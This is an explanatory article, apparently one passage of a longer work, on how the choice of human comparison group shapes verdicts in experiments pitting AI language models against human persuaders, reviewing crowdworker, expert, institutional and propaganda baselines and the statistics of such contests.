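# Choosing the human comparison group in AI persuasion contests

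## What a human comparison group is and how it sets the verdict

An AI persuasion contest is an experiment that compares how much an AI system and a group of human persuaders change other people's attitudes or behaviour. The AI is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It either writes people a message or holds a text conversation with them. The human comparison group, or baseline, is the set of people or human-written texts that researchers compare the AI against.

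The published results conflict. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and humans close to zero. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat every class of human persuader recruited, including world-champion debaters. The 2026 study used newer models, which probably explains some of the gap, but the humans were also different. In the pooled studies, the human persuaders could be paid participants from an online panel, a US public health agency or writers of covert propaganda.

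### How a persuasion contest works

The policy experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues have all the standard parts. Each persuadee (the person the persuader tries to convince) first rated a UK policy stance on three 0-to-100 scales, which the researchers averaged. A web application then randomly assigned the persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was logged on at the time, or a control chat in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations ran for a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadee rated the stance again. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or a machine, and the platform blocked copying and pasting to keep human persuaders from inserting AI text.

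Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before anyone starts arguing, so a difference afterwards comes from the conversation and not from who happened to be in it. The control group handles a subtler problem: people drift a little between two ratings of the same stance even when nobody has argued with them. Subtracting the control group's final attitude removes that drift:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \text{mean attitude after persuasion} - \text{mean attitude after control}$$

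$$\text{AI advantage} = \text{AI's persuasive effect} - \text{human group's persuasive effect}$$

Researchers score attitudes so that a higher number means more agreement with the persuader's side. On a scale from 0 to 100, both quantities are in percentage points (pp). In practice, researchers estimate both with a regression that adjusts for the issue and each persuadee's first rating, which makes the estimates more precise. The outcome can also be a behaviour, such as the share of a £1 bonus that persuadees gave away in a charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

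The control group's mean cancels out of the second formula, so a contest can rank AI and humans without a control group, but it can't show how large either one's effect is. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, random crowdworkers, who were recruited on a paid online platform without any test of persuasive skill, moved persuadees by 4.7 pp. The AI's advantage over them was 8.2 pp, so its effect was about 12.9 pp, more than two and a half times theirs. An 8.2 pp advantage over humans who moved people by 40 pp would be much less striking. Without a control group, readers also can't tell whether two tied persuaders both moved people or both failed to.

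### Changing minds and seeming persuasive

Many experiments on written messages don't measure participants' attitudes. Instead, participants pick the more persuasive of two texts or rate how convincing a single text seems. Jones and Bergen (2024), in their review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, treat such results as self-reported estimates of persuasiveness and cite earlier findings that perceived and actual effectiveness are only weakly related. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of study methods, also warns that readers can rate a message highly without changing their opinion.

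Ratings are cheap to collect, and *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, which is respectable for this kind of research. This correlation means that readers who rate a message highly also tend to agree with it. It doesn't show whether the *message* with the higher average rating changes more minds, which is what a contest has to establish. Suppose the AI's polish adds ten points to every reader's rating but changes nobody's mind any further. The correlation among the AI's readers stays the same, because adding a constant never alters a correlation, but the AI now wins a ratings contest that it would have tied on attitudes.

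A win on ratings and a win on attitude change are separate findings, even against the same human texts, but pooled figures can mix them. Hölbling and colleagues preferred outcomes close to real belief or behaviour when a study included them, but two of their twelve estimates, both from a study of vaccination messages, are based on ratings of perceived effectiveness.

### The choices that make up a baseline

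People differ in persuasive skill, and the same person writes better and worse messages, so there is no single "human" score to compare with an AI's. A study instead reports a summary of some sample of people and their messages, and the researchers had to make several choices to produce it.

The most obvious decision is whom to sample. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that AI had passed human level on tests of language understanding. It contrasts those tests with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue faced Garry Kasparov, a player so strong that a machine able to beat him could beat practically anyone. In the language tests, the "human" was often a crowdworker on a short task, and a machine that beats the average crowdworker may still lose to many people.

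Researchers can accept everyone who signs up or add a screening step. For six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, the human score came only from crowdworkers who scored at or above the median in a training phase. Persuasion researchers can screen people by job, competition record or performance on the persuasion task itself.

Pay and preparation affect how much of their ability people show. Where pay was reported for the human scores in SuperGLUE, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the lowest rates reduced some scores, though they had no experiment to prove it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI, notes that testers can underestimate humans, just as they can underestimate a model, if they do too little to draw out their ability. An artificially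 low human score then makes the AI look more dangerous than it is.

Limits on length, time and tools are easy to overlook because they often formally apply to both sides. A rule that everyone must compose each reply live slows a human typist a great deal but barely affects a language model. A ban on pasting keeps out AI text, but it also prevents professionals from using paragraphs they have already prepared.

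The verdict also depends on how the human group's results are summarized. An average describes the typical member of the group, while a high percentile or a maximum describes its stronger end. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, uses the maximum: at least two experts attempt each task after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading, and the best attempt becomes the human score. The choice of summary can matter even when the people and texts stay the same. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), human-written arguments produced a larger average shift in opinion than AI-written ones (0.833 against 0.721 on the study's rating scale), but a larger share of readers moved in the intended direction after reading the AI's arguments (45.9%). Presumably the human arguments moved fewer people but moved them further. The margin of error on the AI's average was ±0.457, several times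 the gap between the two averages, so this example is better taken as an illustration than as a finding about who writes better.

Most studies change several of these choices together. When Hackenburg and colleagues moved from random crowdworkers to elite debaters, they also raised the pay, added about eight hours of paid research and let the debaters pick the issues for the whole contest. The debaters did better, but we can't tell from that comparison alone how much of the improvement came from skill, pay or research.

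### One AI, three verdicts

Suppose an AI shifts opinion on a policy by 8 points, the average lay writer by 5 and the average professional by 7. Someone also tests ten promising human messages and keeps the strongest, which shifts opinion by 9.

| Human comparison group (invented) | Human effect | AI effect | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lay writer | 5 pp | 8 pp | +3 pp |
| Average professional | 7 pp | 8 pp | +1 pp |
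| Best of ten selected messages | 9 pp | 8 pp | −1 pp |

The AI is the same in every row, but its effect is 60% larger than that of lay writers, barely larger than that of professionals, and smaller than that of the best message. Three research teams could each use a different one of these comparisons and publish conflicting conclusions without any of them making a mistake.

Which row matters depends on the decision. A campaign considering replacing its copywriters should look at the professionals. Someone who wants to know whether AI has passed the limit of human persuasion needs something like the bottom row, but that row is also lopsided because it compares the best of ten human attempts with a typical AI attempt. Giving the AI ten attempts as well would make the comparison more even. And if the 9 comes from the same test that picked the winner, luck probably inflates it.

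Real experiments are also not precise enough to separate all of these rows. Hackenburg and colleagues collected about a thousand conversations per human group, a lot for this field, and their 95% confidence intervals still extended about 1.5 pp to either side of each AI advantage. A contest with that precision would confirm the +3, but would typically show "no significant difference" for both the +1 and the −1.

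### Why "no significant difference" is not a tie

A conventional significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. When the data are not surprising enough, the researcher cannot rule out zero, but many other values also remain plausible. In the invented contest against professionals, the confidence interval would run from roughly −0.5 to +2.5 pp, which includes both zero and a comfortable lead for the AI.

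Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual remedy. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 2 pp, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the AI leads by that much or more and one to rule out that it trails by that much or more. If both tests are significant, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. A quick way to check is to see whether the whole confidence interval fits between −2 and +2. The interval in the invented example does not, so that contest shows neither a win nor a tie.

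One comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues comes much closer to a real tie. When they limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its advantage over coached debaters was 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. That counts as equal if the smallest difference worth caring about is 2 pp, but not if it is 1 pp, because the interval includes differences larger than that.

The distinction matters because weak studies easily produce "ties". Some replication projects counted two non-significant results as a success, and Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) observe in *Replication of null results* that small enough samples can virtually always deliver that outcome. Likewise, a smaller persuasion experiment is more likely to lead to a claim that AI "matches" human persuaders.

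The pooled result from Hölbling and colleagues is fairly precise, but it describes only the average across studies that differed a great deal. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If we assume a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point attitude scale, the top of the interval is an AI advantage of about 2.3 points. About 76% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than sampling noise. The average could therefore be near zero even if the AI won by 4 points in one study and lost by 4 in another.

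Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the conversation format and the subject area explained this variation. None had a significant effect when tested alone. Together, the three explained about 82% of the variation, but the analysis used only twelve estimates, and the researchers warn of overfitting. They did not test whether the kind of human persuader explained any of the variation.

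### Why a contest needs many persuaders

Reports of large persuasion experiments emphasize their thousands of persuadees. The number of persuaders deserves as much attention, because they are a sample too. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a brain-imaging methods paper, makes this point about stimuli, the pictures or words that researchers show participants. Few scientists would trust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, but many routinely compare small sets of stimuli that vary just as much. In a persuasion contest, the stimulus is the persuader or the message.

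The uncertainty in a human group's average effect has roughly two parts:

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{N}$$

SE is the standard error of the average, *P* is the number of persuaders, *N* is the number of conversations, σ_P is the spread of true ability among persuaders, and σ_C is the spread from everything else that varies between conversations. Recruiting more persuadees shrinks only the second part. If professionals differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 3 pp, the first part alone leaves a 95% margin of about ±2.6 pp with five professionals, even if each one talks to ten thousand people. That is too wide to settle the 1-point contest from the table. With 56 professionals, the margin falls to about ±0.8 pp.

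Hackenburg and colleagues had between 19 and 132 persuaders in each human group for their policy experiments, and their statistical model treats both persuaders and persuadees as random draws from a larger population. Ability varied surprisingly little within a group. The estimated standard deviation, based on a few hundred persuaders and pooled across the lay and debater groups, was only 0.7 pp. If that holds elsewhere, a few dozen persuaders are enough for text conversations.

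Contests between written messages are more prone to this problem, because researchers may commission one good text per side and spend the rest of the budget on readers. With a single human text, *P* is 1, and adding readers doesn't shrink the first part of the formula. Having a thousand people read one AI essay and another thousand read one human essay can establish which essay is more persuasive, but it shows little about how AI compares with humans in general.

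## Crowdworkers and other lay writers as the baseline

A contest needs many human persuaders, and online work platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk can supply them cheaply. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paid each Prolific worker about $3.15 for a debate that took a median of 16 minutes including the surveys. At that rate, a thousand human persuaders would cost about $3,000. Crowdworkers are also easy to randomize. Researchers can draw persuaders and persuadees from the same pool and randomly assign who meets a human and who meets an AI, without having to define expertise or recruit experts.

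A baseline of lay writers can show how persuasive an AI is compared with the average platform member, for a particular task and payment. People tend to remember the result as showing whether AI is "as persuasive as humans", which is a broader question.

### Anthropic's 2024 comparison

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024. The researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and prepared a supporting and an opposing claim for each. For each of the 56 claims, three randomly assigned participants wrote defences of about 250 words each, knowing that the most persuasive author would receive a bonus.

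The Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four prompts. In the first three, the researchers asked respectively for an argument that would convince a sceptic, one in the style of an expert persuasive writer and one that used logical reasoning. The fourth let the model make up facts and sources. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again. Three people read each argument, and the researchers averaged the changes in rating across all four prompts to get each model's score.

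The human writers scored highest, but not significantly higher than Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the writers weren't experts in persuasion and that experts might have beaten both them and the AI.

The design implies 168 human arguments with 504 ratings, compared with 224 arguments and 672 ratings for each model. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of about one scale point, the difference between humans and a model would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.12 scale points, or ±2 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Differences in skill between writers would widen it further. A two-point margin is large for judging a tie, because a single written message on a policy issue often moves readers by only 2 to 4 points on the 0-to-100 scale.

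Anthropic also averaged the AI's score over prompts. The prompt that permitted fabrication worked best overall, so the score would probably have been higher if Anthropic had entered only that one. The average reasonably summarizes what the models wrote under varied instructions, but a campaign would use whichever prompt worked best.

In Anthropic's control condition, participants read AI arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions barely moved. This suggests that readers didn't raise their ratings only to please the researchers. But someone who is certain about the freezing point of water has less room to drift than someone considering a question about space ethics for the first time. Any such drift would cancel out when AI arguments are compared with human ones.

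In late 2022, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues compared lay writers with the older models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025). The AI's advantage was 0.3 percentage points on a public smoking ban (95% interval −1.6 to 2.1) and −0.5 points on an assault weapons ban (−1.7 to 0.7).

### GPT-4 in short debates

Salvi and colleagues extended the lay baseline from written messages to live debates. In 600 debates, 900 US participants each argued against either another participant or GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned the proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and the side each participant had to argue. Opponents had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

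In half of the conditions, the opponent could also see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Salvi and colleagues compared every condition with ordinary human opponents who had no such data:

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
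| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first row is a statistically significant difference, and the second is too imprecise to count as a tie.

The study's headline figure is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, and it is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64.4% of its opponents or won 64.4% of its debates. Imagine taking one person who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a human, and discarding the pair if the two persuaders were equally persuasive. GPT-4 was the more persuasive one in 64.4% of the remaining pairs. The number follows from the first row of the table, where an increase of 81.2% means an odds ratio of 1.812:

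$$\frac{1.812}{1+1.812} \approx 0.644$$

An even contest would give 50%. The same conversion gives an interval of about 56% to 72%, and a central estimate of 55% for GPT-4 without personal data. The 64.4% figure excludes ties, which are likely to be common on a five-point scale, so it can make GPT-4's lead sound larger than it would across all pairs. If 40% of pairs were ties, GPT-4 would be ahead in 39% of all pairs and the human in 21%.

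GPT-4 also beat a weak baseline, because the lay debaters did not, on average, persuade their opponents. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move *towards* the side they had been told to argue and away from their opponent's. This isn't very surprising, since they had just spent ten minutes writing arguments for that side.

The original paper also reported that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it (*P* = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed this result to a calculation error. The correct value is *P* = 0.07, with an estimated 48.7% increase in the odds (interval −2.9% to +127.6%). The lead over lay humans still stands, but the experiment can't establish that personal data caused it.

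### Low stakes, unproven skill and assigned sides

These humans may have performed below their ability partly because they had little money at stake. In the smoking-ban experiment by Bai and colleagues, 50 writers competed for a single $100 bonus, which is worth $2 to the average entrant. A writer who doubts she will win has little reason to spend another half hour on her message. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) warns that unmotivated participants may inflate an AI's apparent superiority, although the AI in that study still beat quiz persuaders who could earn money by succeeding. The random crowdworkers who lost to the AI in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth, and had no time to prepare.

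No one had shown that these crowdworkers could persuade people. Salvi and colleagues limited each worker to one debate to prevent differences in skill, so nobody could improve with practice. They excluded 13 debates with empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers, but any dull or half-hearted arguments stayed in the human average. They recommend testing competitive debaters, political campaigners and other experts next.

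Random assignment of sides could also weaken the human arguments, because many people had to defend something they didn't believe. This worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Salvi and colleagues found that how far persuaders agreed with their assigned side made no significant difference (*P* = 0.22). When they reran the analysis using only persuaders who believed their side, GPT-4 with personal data still won, with odds 122.8% higher. But with the smaller sample, the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%, too wide to tell whether sincere opponents narrowed the gap. Bai and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only writers who already supported the policy, at 60 or more out of 100. These writers still didn't beat GPT-3, an early model.

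### When AI writes the human texts

A crowdworker who earns a fixed amount for a text can finish sooner by asking a chatbot to write it. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed. It flagged 33% to 46% of the new summaries as AI-assisted, depending on how strict the threshold was. There were only 46 new summaries, so the true rate could lie well outside that range.

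Prolific had a similar problem a month later. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI when nobody had told them not to. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and displayed the source text as an image to prevent copying. Asking workers afterwards is not a reliable check, since only 11 of the 31 workers whom strict criteria identified as AI users admitted it.

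More recent estimates of AI use vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute privacy survey in mid-2025 and looked for suspicious patterns of copying and pasting and for admissions of AI use. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. Asking Prolific participants not to use AI brought the figure to zero.

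The 30% and 8% figures from Prolific aren't directly comparable, because the older studies asked for a tedious summary of at least 100 words, while Xu and Malkin asked for short opinions and used a different detection method. A 250-word persuasive essay seems closer to the summary task. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 of whom had noticed AI-written ones. The other 56 may have received fewer such answers, or may not have checked for them.

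The effect on a persuasion contest is easy to work out. Let *A* be the tested AI's persuasive effect, *H* the effect of genuinely human texts, *W* the effect of the texts that workers get from their own chatbots, and *c* the share of such texts in the "human" group. Then:

$$\text{measured AI advantage} = A - [(1-c)H + cW]$$

If the workers' chatbots are as persuasive as the tested AI, so that *W* = *A*, the measured difference reduces to (1 − *c*)(*A* − *H*). Contamination shrinks it towards zero, whichever side is ahead. Suppose the AI moves readers by 8 percentage points and lay writers without chatbots move them by 5. With 30% contamination, the AI's measured advantage falls from 3 points to 2.1. At the Mechanical Turk rate it falls to 0.5, which would not be statistically significant in most experiments.

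Workers can even reverse the result if they use a better chatbot than the one under test. For example, an older model with an effect of 5.5 pp is more persuasive than the same lay writers, whose own text has an effect of 5 pp. But if 30% of them submit text from a newer model with an effect of 8 pp, the human group's average rises to 5.9 pp, and the older model wrongly appears less persuasive than the lay writers.

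Crowdworkers recruited after ChatGPT's release may have used AI to write their messages, so a tie between them and an AI is weaker evidence of human ability than it looks. Such contamination is a poor explanation for a clear AI win, however. Bai and colleagues collected their data in November and December 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, so their human messages are probably among the least contaminated available.

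Contamination also changes how much the human texts vary. In the 2023 Prolific experiments, Veselovsky and colleagues found that AI-assisted summaries kept more of the essential keywords than human ones (40.1% against 31.2%) and were much more similar to each other. If the same happens with persuasive messages, the human average rises, but eccentric messages, perhaps including a few brilliant ones, disappear.

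Trying to stop crowdworkers from using AI can leave the AI competing against less careful humans, which exaggerates its advantage. When Veselovsky and colleagues directly asked workers not to use AI, the summaries that appeared to be human-written kept fewer keywords. Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk and got irrelevant or near-empty answers from 29.4% of participants, while at least 27.5% may have used AI anyway.

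Deleting suspicious texts afterwards creates a different distortion, because people who use AI may not be typical. In Xu and Malkin's data, only 67.4% of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. Dropping the suspected users would leave a more attentive group than the one the researchers recruited. Live debates may make cheating harder because they leave little time to consult a chatbot, but Salvi and colleagues banned AI tools in theirs and still excluded 20 debates, roughly 3%, for clear signs of AI use or plagiarism.

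### When lay persuaders are the right comparison

Still, a lay baseline is sometimes the right one for the research question. Much persuasion happens between ordinary people, in family arguments and in comments under news articles. Bai and colleagues call the persuasive capacity of everyday people "a critical benchmark of human-like performance". They also worry about someone using AI to impersonate large numbers of citizens, for instance in letters to newspapers and elected officials. To estimate how much those letters could accomplish, we need to compare AI with the citizens it would imitate rather than with champion debaters.

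Hackenburg and colleagues point out that political campaigns already have volunteers hold two-way text conversations with large numbers of voters. A campaign thinking of using a chatbot instead should care how the chatbot compares with those volunteers, most of whom presumably have no special training.

Lay writers can also serve as a fixed reference point for comparing AI models with each other. Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether newer and larger Claude models were more persuasive than older ones, and the answer doesn't depend on how skilled the humans were. Across studies, however, the reference point stays fixed only if crowdworkers remain equally persuasive. If more workers use AI each year, the "human" score will rise as chatbots improve, and the models' progress will look smaller than it is.

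Crowdworkers are an imperfect substitute for the ordinary people who do most of the persuading. A campaign volunteer has chosen a cause and gives up free time for it, and someone who argues in the comments on a news article has usually chosen both the topic and the side. Even the writers whom Bai and colleagues screened for agreement were paid to write about a subject someone else had chosen.

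## Professional writers, institutions and subject experts as the baseline

An AI that beats crowdworkers may still be of little use to a campaign that can hire professionals. Jones and Bergen point out that industries, including advertising and political campaigning, have worked to refine persuasion. AI might therefore change very little if it can't improve on the best messages people already produce. Testing whether it can requires stronger human opponents than the average Prolific worker.

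Several research teams have compared AI with experts, and the AI usually did at least as well. But the experts ranged from graduate students to political consultants. Researchers usually chose them for their job or training, without evidence that they could change anyone's mind.

### What "expert" can mean

People use "expertise" to mean three things. One is knowledge of the subject, such as an immunologist's knowledge of vaccines. Another is professional experience of writing persuasive text, such as an advertising copywriter's. The third is a demonstrated ability to persuade, meaning that the person's messages change readers' attitudes or behaviour more than somebody else's do.

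A person can easily have subject knowledge, professional experience or demonstrated persuasive power without having the other two. An immunologist may write dull leaflets. A copywriter may have twenty years' experience but never have seen a controlled test of her work, and an amateur may happen to write the message that persuades the most readers. If we want to know whether AI is more persuasive than skilled persuaders, the comparison group needs demonstrated persuasive power, because knowledge and experience are only indirect signs of it.

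Labels such as "professional" can also be looser than they sound. In *What Makes a Message Persuasive?*, Duerr, Lange and Gloor (2021) watched nine people edit an email, such as a request for a loan, to make it more persuasive. They classed a diplomat, an education policy maker, a private investigator and a graduate student in digital government as professional-level persuasive writers, but not a marketing manager. They may have had good reasons, but most readers would probably imagine a different group. They concluded that the professional-level writers wrote more persuasive texts, but they based this on interviews and recordings of the editing.

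### Behavioural scientists and donation appeals

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with two groups of human writers. The model and both groups wrote social media posts of at most 280 characters, each asking for donations to one of six US cancer charities.

In Study 1, the human writers were 16 graduate and postgraduate students with academic training in the behavioural sciences. They received the same instructions as the AI and could search the internet but not use AI tools. In Study 2, 164 US crowdworkers wrote the human posts for $1 each, and the writers of the ten most successful posts received another $10. Caffier and colleagues reused the AI posts from Study 1.

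The persuadees, 658 in Study 1 and 642 in Study 2, each saw six posts on a single page, three by humans and three by the AI, and were not told who wrote them. Each source's three posts were one generic post, one addressed to the reader's own demographic group (by age, gender, politics and religiosity) and one addressed to a different group. The persuadees could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. They also marked each post "Like", "Neutral" or "Dislike" and rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

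| Outcome | Study 1: AI | Study 1: behavioural scientists | Study 2: AI | Study 2: paid lay writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given per post | 14.2% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Average share of a donor's gifts | 52.7% | 47.3% | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| Likes (from −1 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.54 | about 0.60 | about 0.39 |
| Persuasiveness rating (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.46 |

The AI's lead was statistically significant on every outcome in both studies, but the amounts of money were tiny. An AI post earned about 0.15 cents more than a behavioural scientist's post, and 0.28 cents more than a lay writer's. The six posts also competed for the same ten cents, so some of the money an AI post gained came from human posts. No control group saw a plain list of charities, so we don't know how much either kind of post increased giving.

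In Study 1, the AI's standardized advantage was larger on ratings (0.23) than on donations (0.11). But the average ratings include posts aimed at the wrong readers, which reduced the AI's lead. In Study 2, it led in ratings by 0.54 points for generic posts and 0.40 for correctly targeted ones, but only 0.11 for mistargeted ones. A charity would normally use only generic or correctly targeted posts.

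The AI's lead in donors' gifts was 5.3 percentage points against writers with behavioural training (95% interval 0.9 to 9.7) and 10.6 points against lay writers (4.5 to 16.7). Caffier and colleagues suggest that the trained writers may have had stronger writing or argumentation skills. But if we treat the two studies as independent, the difference between the leads has an interval from about −2 to +13 points. It could easily be due to chance, so the comparison doesn't show that behavioural training helps.

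The lay and trained writers also differed in more than background. The lay writers could win a bonus and wrote their targeted posts for people like themselves, while each trained writer had to address several demographic groups. The lay writers' posts were shorter too, averaging 30 words, compared with 39 for the trained writers and 36 for the AI.

The two studies also had different audiences. Because the AI posts were the same in both, their ratings give a rough measure of how generous each audience was. Those ratings fell by 0.28 points in Study 2, so the second audience was probably harder to impress. The human ratings fell from 4.84 to 4.46, a drop of 0.38, which is only 0.10 more than the AI's. Comparing the raw human scores would therefore make the gap between trained and lay writers look almost four times as large as it was relative to the AI.

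The experiments provide good evidence that GPT-4.5 wrote more successful short appeals than either group, and weak evidence that the trained writers were better than the lay ones. They don't show how GPT-4.5 compares with specialist fundraising writers, whom Caffier and colleagues say they didn't test and recommend testing next. Behavioural scientists know a good deal about persuasion, but that is closer to subject knowledge than to demonstrated skill at persuading people.

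### Official vaccine messages

Researchers can avoid recruiting experts by using text that an institution has already published. In *Working with AI to persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) used ten COVID-19 vaccine posts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, taken from its communication toolkit and social media accounts. They assumed that official posts were of consistent professional quality, so they saw no need to look for especially good ones.

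GPT-3, released in 2020, produced unreliable text, and one of its messages included advice to take "the information you learned from the vaccine insert" to a doctor. The researchers tried several kinds of prompt and obtained 92 messages, of which only 22 were accurate, relevant and recognizably persuasive without editing. They chose ten usable messages to represent the AI's best output. The study therefore compared ten hand-picked AI messages with ten official posts that nobody had screened for persuasiveness.

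Karinshak and colleagues had 852 crowdworkers each read one message without a source label. The crowdworkers rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and better argued than the CDC's, although the researchers had predicted that the CDC's would do better. Readers of GPT-3's messages also reported more favourable attitudes towards vaccination. The gap was widest among unvaccinated readers, whose average attitude on a nine-point scale was 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after a CDC one. But the researchers didn't measure attitudes beforehand or include a group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether GPT-3's messages improved attitudes or the CDC's made them worse.

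A second experiment, with 1,496 participants, found the same advantage for GPT-3 when the messages had no source label. This makes it more likely that these ten GPT-3 messages were better received than these ten CDC posts. It is weaker evidence about CDC posts in general, because the experiment used nearly identical versions of the same twenty messages.

The second experiment also showed some participants a source label, which the researchers assigned at random regardless of who wrote the message. Without a label, GPT-3's messages scored 3.93 out of 5 for argument strength, and the CDC's scored 3.60. When both carried the CDC's name, the scores were 3.81 and 3.82. GPT-3's 0.33-point lead disappeared, but with roughly 190 people in each group, the averages are too uncertain to rule out a small lead.

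Hiding the source is the right choice for comparing the wording alone. But the public normally sees a CDC post under the CDC's name, so a comparison without labels leaves out how trust in the CDC, or distrust of it, affects how persuasive the post is.

### Why existing institutional text can be a weak opponent

Institutions write for purposes that a persuasion experiment doesn't measure. One of the CDC posts told readers that they were fully vaccinated two weeks after their last dose. That is useful to someone who has already booked an appointment, but it could still score badly with participants, who were judging, among other things, whether the message gave them an important reason to get vaccinated.

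Official writers also have to be accurate and meet legal requirements. Civis Analytics' *Five data-driven steps for more effective, more persuasive COVID-19 vaccine messaging* says campaigns must include safety information for legal and transparency reasons. It recommends keeping this information separate from claims about effectiveness, because mentioning safety can bring hesitation back and cancel some of the persuasive gain. An AI message written for an experiment can leave safety information out.

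GPT-3 had no such obligations, and only 40% to 73% of its messages were accurate, depending on the type of prompt. Human reviewers removed the false ones before the contest, so those messages didn't lower its average score. A health agency using GPT-3 would have to pay people to do that checking.

In some studies, the AI starts from the institution's text. Gullison and Fu (2025), in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, showed participants pairs of vaccine messages, each with an original and a version reworked by ChatGPT. Participants rated the ChatGPT versions slightly higher overall. This is a good test of whether an AI editor can improve an existing message, but a weaker test of whether the AI or the original author writes better, since the AI had a finished draft to work from and the author didn't.

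Covert propaganda seems a harder baseline to beat, because its writers want to persuade and don't have to be accurate. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) used a preregistered survey experiment to compare news articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3. It measured how far US respondents agreed with each article's main claim.

GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, but less so than the original propaganda without human help. When a fluent English speaker improved the prompt, selected the better outputs or did both, the articles became as persuasive as the propaganda "under certain conditions", Goldstein and colleagues wrote in their abstract. In a later policy brief, they made the stronger claim that such articles were, on average, as persuasive as the real propaganda or more so. Both claims are about a person working with GPT-3,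 but a reader could easily remember them as saying that GPT-3 alone matched professional propagandists.

AI may be useful to propagandists even if its articles are only as persuasive as those of their human writers. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of a Russian-backed website that had started using AI. The site published significantly more, and its articles were no less persuasive than before.

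### Political consultants and advertising professionals

Researchers can avoid the mismatch in aims by asking professionals to write for the experiment itself. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited eight political consultants with experience in messaging strategy. The consultants wrote for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. Each message had to be under 200 words, and the researchers collected three for each position, 18 in all.

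GPT-4 received nearly the same instruction and also wrote three messages for each position. In other conditions, it first had to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican. This role-play gave it no significant overall advantage, so the version without it is the simplest to compare with the consultants. The 4,955 participants rated their support for the statements after reading one message on each issue, or none in the control group.

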